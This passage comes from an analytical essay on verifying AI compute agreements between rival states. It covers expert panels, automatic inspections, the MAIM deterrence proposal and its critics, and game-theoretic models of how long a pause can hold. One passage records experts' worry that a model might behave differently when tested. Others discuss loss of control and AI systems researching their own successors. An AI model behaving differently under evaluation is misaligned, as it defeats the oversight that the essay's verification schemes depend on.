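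| Members from both sides | Makes bias easier to spot | Members may vote with their governments |
| Automatic inspection after an alarm | Replaces argument with new evidence | Governments could provoke alarms to gain access |

Investigations of chemical attacks in Syria show that a narrow question can produce a finding that rival governments accept, but leave responsibility unsettled. In 2013 the United Nations asked a team to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not by whom. The team found clear evidence of sarin near Damascus. The United States and Russia both accepted that it was sarin, though they continued to dispute who had fired it. A later international body was also asked to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. A compute panel that reports only that a site performed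 at least 3 × 10²⁴ undeclared FLOP may likewise last longer than one that must also say who ordered the work.

Experts can support setting thresholds in advance and still disagree about which to choose. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers came from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored highest, at 1.56. Opinions varied most on whether to define some thresholds by training compute, and nearly as much on whether a capability threshold should decide if a developer has to pause.

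Answers also differed by sector. Experts outside the private sector favoured using compute thresholds to select systems for closer scrutiny, with an average of 0.79, while those in the private sector were slightly against, at −0.17. The private-sector group was small, at about a fifth of those who gave their sector, and the survey is now two years old. The difference still suggests that whoever chooses the panel's members has some influence over its verdict.

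It is particularly hard to set a limit on automated AI research. At a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, participants noted that AI already helps to improve AI and that this is a matter of degree, so any limit would be somewhat arbitrary and open to challenge. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* also records their worry that a model might behave differently when tested. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report indicators such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of algorithmic progress. The parties could agree that a certain change in these indicators triggers a review, even if they can't agree what the change would mean. The threshold would still be arbitrary, but it would be much easier to defend than one that triggered sanctions.

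Publishing dissent lets readers judge the strength of a finding. If a report says that seven of nine members think a violation more likely than not, and that the other two blame a faulty meter, inspectors know to check the meter. They might not learn that from a unanimous text full of compromises. The accused government will quote the two dissenters, but it would probably learn of the disagreement anyway, as the public did in the Vela case, and leaked dissent makes the official finding look dishonest. Members could also state their probabilities and name the evidence that would change their minds, which would have been useful in every dispute described here.

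Including experts from both rival states improves a panel's accuracy less than its size implies if those experts vote with their governments. A panel might have four Americans, four Chinese and three members from other countries, and decide by majority. If all 11 judged independently and each was right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. If the American and Chinese members vote with their governments, and the governments disagree, the other three decide the case, and their majority is right only about 90% of the time. Requiring unanimity would be worse, since the accused state's members could block any finding. The national members are still valuable because they can question witnesses and check for themselves that nobody has tampered with the data.

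Automatic inspection does the most to improve a weak alarm because it produces a different kind of evidence. Suppose an inspection confirms 90% of real violations and wrongly confirms 1% of innocent cases. Of the 135 cases the panel flagged, inspectors would confirm 36 violations and about one innocent case, so about 97% of confirmed cases would be violations. Four of the 98 cases they cleared would also be violations, a rate of about 4%, which is slightly lower than the rate before the panel flagged any cases.

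The inspection has to follow without a political decision, or states will argue over whether it should happen. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, an inspection would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one state demands of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, but no state has ever demanded one. Having to make an accusation apparently deters governments even when they would probably get their inspection. An inspection triggered automatically by a discrepancy in the chip register would need no accuser, and it would avoid a quota of visits like the one the United States and the Soviet Union argued over in 1963.

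The trigger would have to be a measurement that neither side can forge, since a government might otherwise fake an alarm to get inside a rival's data centres. The inspectors would also have to arrive while the chips and records were still there. A large site can exceed the draft treaty's limit within days, so a panel that takes eight months to report, as Ruina's did, could only explain what had already happened.

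## Deterrence when the evidence is uncertain

A government that thinks there is a 30% chance its rival has committed a violation still has to decide what to do. It could demand an inspection under a treaty, but under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) it might have to decide whether to attack a data centre.

### How MAIM is meant to work

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that losing control of it could endanger everyone. They conclude that rivals would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and that a government that expected this would have much less reason to start one.

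The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project is finished and before suffering any harm itself.

The proposal includes an escalation ladder of increasingly severe attacks. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a rival's training run, then launch open cyberattacks, destroy data centres and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. The two sides would also discuss red lines, build data centres far from cities and avoid hardening them against attack. More stable versions of MAIM would add inspections and other verification.

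Its main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. To tell whether a rival is approaching this line, a government would need to know how many chips the rival has, what the chips are doing and how much the research still depends on people. Satellites can help only with the number of chips. AI systems doing research are already trained, so much of their computing is inference, and a sensor that detects training might not distinguish them from a busy customer service system. An outsider would probably need informants or stolen documents to learn how much people still contribute.

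### Whether a vague red line can deter

David Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three concern the red line: nobody should be able to take the unwanted step without crossing it, and the deterring state must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. That state needs credible means and a credible will to use them. The threatened penalty must outweigh the gain, and the target must care about both.

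Abecassis thinks MAIM fails mainly because of its red line. A recursion comes very late, perhaps shortly before a decisive advantage, so monitors would have almost no margin for error. Developers also approach it gradually, with each model speeding up research a little more than the last, so no single step may seem to justify an attack. An earlier line based on capabilities would also be hard for a foreign government to judge from a distance, because developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do and can improve a model considerably after its initial training.

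In the main reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and his colleague Khoja (2025) argue that most projections have recursive AI development taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. A state can also clarify a vague line through continuing talks or by starting with mild sabotage.

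*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, gives a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would not respond.

These examples show that a threat can work without a precise line. They don't answer Abecassis's point about monitoring, because in both cases the victim can see what happened. A blackout is obvious, and radar shows the jet. Only the response is uncertain. Under MAIM, the threatened state may also be unsure whether its rival did anything, so restraint protects the rival less, since it could be attacked anyway.

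Mild sabotage works as a warning only if the victim recognises it as sabotage, knows who was responsible and understands what to stop doing. A developer that blames a failed training run on a software fault has not been warned. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it, but that may be true only when the sabotage is meant to stop a project rather than send a warning.

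### Getting the evidence in the first place

Under the proposal, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs the threat to get inspections, but can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see without them. He suggests the way out would be to threaten assets that have no clear connection with dangerous AI. He calls this unprecedented, and states would have reason to resist it as blackmail.

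Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can start with spying and later develop into verification. This breaks the circle if spies can see enough to support a first, crude threat. Their case rests partly on the poor security of most AI laboratories. Public evidence doesn't reliably show how well spies would do. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold expects American agencies to find Chinese laboratories harder to penetrate than Chinese agencies find American ones.

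A state could also make the threat conditional on its rival refusing inspection, which everyone can see. This removes the circularity but punishes secrecy rather than dangerous AI. It also requires the threatening state to hold back once its rival complies. Iraq readmitted UN weapons inspectors in November 2002, but the United States and its allies invaded four months later, although the inspectors had found no stockpiles.

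Arnold raises four problems with observing a rival's AI progress. Chips and data centres are imperfect guides to progress, because a new algorithm may matter more. A breakthrough could come faster than analysts can recognise it. Intelligence services have too much to watch when work is spread over many laboratories and sites. And spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its technology, so the monitoring could cause a crisis.

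In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead in AI, when it is actually preparing a national cloud service. An attack on those chips would start a conflict over a threat that didn't exist. In another, the analysts miss a powerful new model design and respond too late. Arnold fears that each side would expect the other to strike on suspicion, and so would want to strike first.

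Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say that it would do so in any race to superintelligence. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty, but it could make mistakes more dangerous. A government that misreads a cloud project might respond by spending more on its own AI, but if its doctrine calls for sabotage, it may attack instead.

The reply therefore works only if states would attack each other's projects even without such a doctrine. Hendrycks and Khoja believe they would. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees little sign that either government currently thinks this way. Abecassis also considers it an open question why states have not yet gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage.

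### Whether sabotage would work

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were among the earliest critics. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, they argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious moment to start one. A state might also finish its superintelligence before it was attacked and use it to prevent the attack. The two sides would watch each other in what the three critics call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr later restated their argument.

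Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay an AI project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In war games Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams constantly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed them and never stopped them. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

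A simple calculation shows why delay may not deter. Suppose that an attack destroys a project but does no other harm. A state then tries its luck whenever

(1 − chance that sabotage succeeds) × value of success > cost of the project.

If a project costs a tenth of what success would be worth, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to make the project unattractive. Sabotage has to be even more reliable if the payoff is larger. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because its case for extreme measures depends on the payoff being enormous.

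Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, assess whether MAIM has seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear warning of an attack, knowledge of who launched it and an arsenal that would survive it. They find most of these features missing or doubtful in AI. They also note that China would have to consider American retaliation before sabotaging an American project, since US policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

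Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a preventive attack doesn't depend on retaliation, so it doesn't require an arsenal that survives a first strike. That rules out part of the comparison, but the attack still has to work, and the attacker has to be willing to face the consequences. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily, and a supply chain that states could block for months or years. This is convincing for the largest sites, which satellites can see, but not for a small hidden project.

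They also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and it might choose less dangerous methods. If it hardened its sites despite warnings, that would confirm its hostile intentions to others.

Hardening data centres after an attack is weak evidence of a government's intentions, because an innocent state would also protect itself. Suppose that 90% of guilty governments harden their data centres after sabotage, and so do 70% of innocent ones. A state that thought there was a 30% chance its rival was guilty should raise that estimate to only about 36% after seeing the rival harden its data centres. Attacks can also cut off sources of evidence. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA.

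Delaney tries to put a number on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that feels threatened:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through attacks | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |
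| All three | about 25% |

The estimates are personal judgements. If each of the three were ten percentage points higher, the result would be about 39%. Delaney adds that even if such a regime emerged, its survival would depend on verification, because each side would otherwise be tempted to break out first.

### Earlier red lines and tougher targets

Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at things outsiders can see more easily, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A ban on uninspected sites above 100 MW, for example, would be much easier to monitor by satellite than a ban on automated research, though it wouldn't cover a site with 290 chips. It would also be harder to enforce militarily, because a large data centre isn't dangerous in itself and few governments would risk a war over one. An early red line is therefore better suited to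 milder responses, such as sanctions or a halt to chip deliveries.

Some of the RAND critics want to make attacks less useful instead. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps, so no single moment will give one side absolute dominance. He recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence gathering and make their societies more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to make the AI industry more resilient, so that conflict becomes less attractive without technological progress slowing.

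Resilience would make a false alarm less dangerous, since neither side could expect to gain much from a sudden attack. But Mazarr's measures include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make an agreement on compute harder to verify. Protective walls, backup power and better air defences would also increase resilience without hiding how many chips a country has.

### How false alarms weaken a threat

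Two small calculations show how much depends on the quality of the evidence. The first concerns a state that is tempted to cheat. Let *d* be the chance that it suffers a penalty if it is guilty and *f* the chance that it suffers the same penalty if it is innocent. Cheating brings the gain but exposes the state to *d* × penalty. Compliance still exposes it to *f* × penalty. The state is better off complying when

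(d − f) × penalty > gain from cheating.

A state is deterred only by the difference between its chance of being penalized if it cheats and its chance if it complies, because it can't avoid the rest of the risk by complying. The table applies this to the panel, the intelligence agency and the follow-up inspection from the previous section. It assumes that every alarm leads to the penalty, except where inspectors follow up, in which case only confirmed alarms do. The last row adds a case with poor evidence.

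| Source of evidence | d | f | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Expected penalty for an innocent state, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, then inspection | 72% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 0.001 |
| Panel alone | 80% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence agency alone | 90% | 30% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Poor evidence | 55% | 35% | 5 | 1.75 |

The agency catches more violators than the panel but deters them less because it accuses so many innocent states. Adding an inspection hardly changes the penalty needed to deter violations but removes almost all the risk to innocent states.

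When evidence is poor, the penalty must be five times the gain from cheating to deter it. An innocent state would then expect to lose 1.75 times that gain through wrongful penalties, and would join the agreement only if membership were worth more than that loss. Harsher penalties can therefore compensate for poor evidence in theory, but discourage honest states from joining.

No state can opt out of MAIM, so innocent states bear this risk too. A state could reduce it only by making its compliance easier to see or by making itself harder to attack.

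### When a threatened state acts

The second calculation concerns the government that receives an alarm. If it acts, it pays a cost, such as retaliation or a damaged relationship. If it waits and the violation is real, it suffers a loss that action would have avoided. It does better by acting when

probability of violation > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided.

Suppose two governments accept the same finding, a 30% chance that a rival has broken the agreement. One thinks a strike would do a fifth as much harm as the violation it would stop, so its threshold is 20% and it strikes. The other thinks a strike would do half as much harm as the violation, so its threshold is 50% and it waits. Neither has misunderstood the evidence. A rival that knows the finding but not a government's threshold can't predict whether that government will strike.

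Doubt about whether sabotage would work raises the threshold for attacking. If an attack has only a 50% chance of working, it avoids half the loss on average, so the first government's threshold rises from 20% to 40% and it should wait. If the chance is 11%, the Stuxnet figure, no finding would justify an attack.

Extreme stakes lower the probability of a violation at which a government would attack. If it considers the loss 100 times worse than the consequences of attacking, it would attack at any probability above 1%. In the previous section's example, a clean report from the panel still left a 1.2% chance of a violation, so such a government would attack even after experts had cleared its rival. This supports the RAND critics' fear of premature attack, which would come from beliefs about the stakes as well as from faulty sensors.

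Fear of a rival's attack also makes a government more willing to attack. Suppose it would lose 2 units by attacking and 5 units from a successful violation. If the chance of a violation is 30%, its expected loss from waiting is 1.5 units, so it waits. If it also sees a 40% chance that its rival will strike first and do 1.5 units of damage, its expected loss from waiting rises to 2.1 units, so it attacks, even though the evidence about the rival's AI hasn't changed. This is Arnold's spiral, and it assumes that an attack would prevent the rival's own strike, which is far from certain.

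A government can often gather more evidence before deciding whether to act. The first government loses 1 if it acts at once and 5 if it fails to stop a real violation, which makes its average loss from waiting 1.5. If an inspection would confirm 90% of real violations and wrongly confirm 1% of false ones, and the government acts only on confirmed cases, its average loss falls to about 0.43. Inspecting first remains the better choice unless a real violator has more than about a 53% chance of succeeding before the inspectors report.

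### An agreement with a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a formal model of how long two rivals could keep a pause on frontier AI if each may secretly resume work. The time left to respond is central to the model. Some of its numbers come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *Plan A*.

In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader when both are supposed to stop for 36 months. A follower that cheats advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's existing work. Learning provides 81% of its progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

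Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months, so a programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster. After 12 months of pause, it needs 8.6 months to catch up, and after 24 months it needs only 5.7. The response window shrinks even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

Gan then calculates what each country gains or loses. A payoff is the value of whatever survives, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, minus costs. In the example, each country gets:

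| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country gets a higher payoff by advancing, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although they would each get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme and reduces the cheater's payoff to 1.0. Let *m* be the average number of findings a month when a country is cheating and *w* the response window in months. The chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−mw). Compliance is at least as attractive as cheating when

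2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw), which gives m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w.

This is the deterrence bound, the least monitoring that makes cheating unattractive. The participation bound is the most monitoring that both countries will pay for. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, and monitoring costs 27 units for each unit of *m*, so

m ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056.

Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.056, using unrounded values). Gan calls this minimum the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter the follower costs more than the agreement is worth.

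| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed a month | Payoff from a pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough and the agreement can last until month 31.8. The time left in the pause, rather than cost, sets that date. With only 4.2 months left, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't support an agreement even at the start.

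In this example, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating has only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. This is enough because cheating brings only a modest gain over a pause, and discovery brings a larger loss. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a cheater at the start would need six times as much monitoring. This would cost about 5.2 units, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

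### What the clock leaves out

Gan's model assumes that every finding is true and public, and Gan lists false findings among the omissions that could make agreement harder. In a rough extension of the model, a 10% chance that a mistaken finding restarts the race, whether or not anyone has cheated, lowers the expected gain from a pause from 1.5 to 1.35. The countries will then pay for less monitoring and need a window of about 7.7 months, so cooperation ends at about month 16 instead of month 18.9. With a 30% chance, it ends between months 7 and 8.

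Other assumptions matter as much. Gan chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, without evidence to estimate them. The costs cover resources but not the secrets inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. The game also has only one round of decisions. Even with enough monitoring, the two countries could end up racing if each expected the other to race.

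The leader's response window is fixed at 12 months. If it also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the date moves earlier, to month 12.4. More equal rivals also have less time. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost.

Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat. In the simulation, however, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. The result therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state could use it before its rival recovered.

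The threat to restart the race can also fail. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the simulation, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather stay behind than race. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can be supported only until month 10.4. A government that believes AI is extremely dangerous may therefore find it hard to make a credible threat to resume racing. It would then need another penalty, such as sanctions.

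The exact dates deserve little confidence, but the mechanism is plausible and useful to negotiators. A fixed rule that violations must be detected within a year would work at the start of this pause but fail by month 12, when growth in computing power has cut the time a cheater needs to less than nine months. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the parties froze the number of chips, the time a cheater needs would stop shrinking in the model. An agreement that lets both countries keep building data centres therefore needs monitoring that improves as they build.

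### Other models of the same rivalry

Gan contrasts the model with Robert Powell's 2006 work on shifts in power, in which states may fight even with perfect information. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units, and one of them is developing advanced AI. The threatened state has a 50% chance of winning a war today and would lose 10 units by fighting, so it expects to get 40 from a war. Once its rival has advanced AI, its chance of winning will fall to 10%, and it will expect to get nothing from a war. The rival can promise to leave it 40 units anyway, but nothing would force the rival to keep that promise, so the threatened state may attack today.

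In this example, better evidence would only show the threatened state more clearly that it is about to lose. A mutual pause addresses the cause by preventing the shift, but verification then has to assure each side that the shift isn't happening in secret.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also uses game theory. It concludes that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose because it raises the risks of war, loss of control and damage to democracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. This conclusion suggests a change to Gan's example, which assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe if one country advances alone. If that chance were above 34%, secret progress would be worth less than a mutual pause, even to a country that escaped detection.

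The two countries would then mainly need reassurance. At a 36% risk, each would prefer to pause if it were at least 85% sure that the other was pausing too, and would otherwise race. A false alarm could therefore destroy an agreement that neither side wanted to break. The problem negotiators face depends on what leaders believe about the danger, and the two leaders may disagree. Gan also cites a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues of how uncertainty about national capabilities affects the safety choices of states in a race.

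### Responding in steps

Gan notes that a US government assessment of verification under START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. A compute agreement could set a different response for each level of evidence, so that a weak alarm would lead to a question and only strong evidence would lead to a serious penalty.

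The thresholds in the table follow from the earlier rule. They assume that the burden of a question is 1% of the loss it could help to avoid, that of an inspection 5%, that of a temporary suspension 20% and that of sanctions 50%. Governments would disagree about these figures, but they could negotiate them before anyone was under suspicion.

| Response | Worth considering above | What the evidence has to show | What a mistake costs |
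|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1% | A discrepancy, such as missing chips | A few days of staff time |
| Inspection | 5% | Which site or records to examine | Exposure of some secrets |
| Suspension of work at the site | 20% | That a violation there is plausible and may soon be complete | Lost computing time |
| Sanctions | 50% | That a violation occurred and which state is responsible | Economic damage and lost trust |

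A 30% finding would justify the first three responses but not sanctions. Sanctions also require attribution. In the earlier example, the chain from chip to government gave 59% confidence, which would barely pass the threshold. A suspension doesn't need this chain because it stops the machines regardless of who controls them.

A government's response to an inspection request also provides evidence. If 90% of guilty governments would refuse a limited inspection and only 10% of innocent ones would, a refusal would raise a 30% probability of guilt to about 79%. But if inspectors could look at anything, many innocent governments would refuse too, and a refusal would be much weaker evidence. A narrow right of inspection may therefore give the parties more information than a broad one that states routinely resist.

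A treaty's main advantage over escalating sabotage is that questions and inspections improve the evidence before members take drastic steps, whereas a sabotaged state has a strong incentive to reveal less. But sabotage can stop a project without the rival's consent, which a treaty can't do if its members refuse to cooperate.

Each step takes time. In Gan's example, a one-month delay between a finding and the response moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. A procedure that allows two weeks for questions, six for an inspection and four for a decision would take about three months and, on the same figures, would fail after roughly month 7. Political hesitation can add much more time, as it did in the Megaspeed case.

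Low limits on compute leave even less time, because a large site can pass the MIRI draft treaty's limit before its operator has answered the first letter. The parties would have to suspend suspicious work before asking questions about it. A suspension is tolerable because the developer can save its model and continue later. At the earlier price of $2.50 per chip-hour, suspending a site with 10,000 H100s for a week would cost about $4.2 million. If a panel wrongly flagged 95 such sites, compensating them all would cost the parties about $400 million.

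Governments can't reverse a missile strike if the evidence behind it turns out to be wrong, and they may not be able to reverse a cyberattack that destroys equipment. Responses that are easy to reverse can rest on weaker evidence, provided they begin automatically and end on a fixed date unless inspectors find evidence of a violation. Without a fixed end date, a government could use repeated alarms to keep a rival's data centres switched off.
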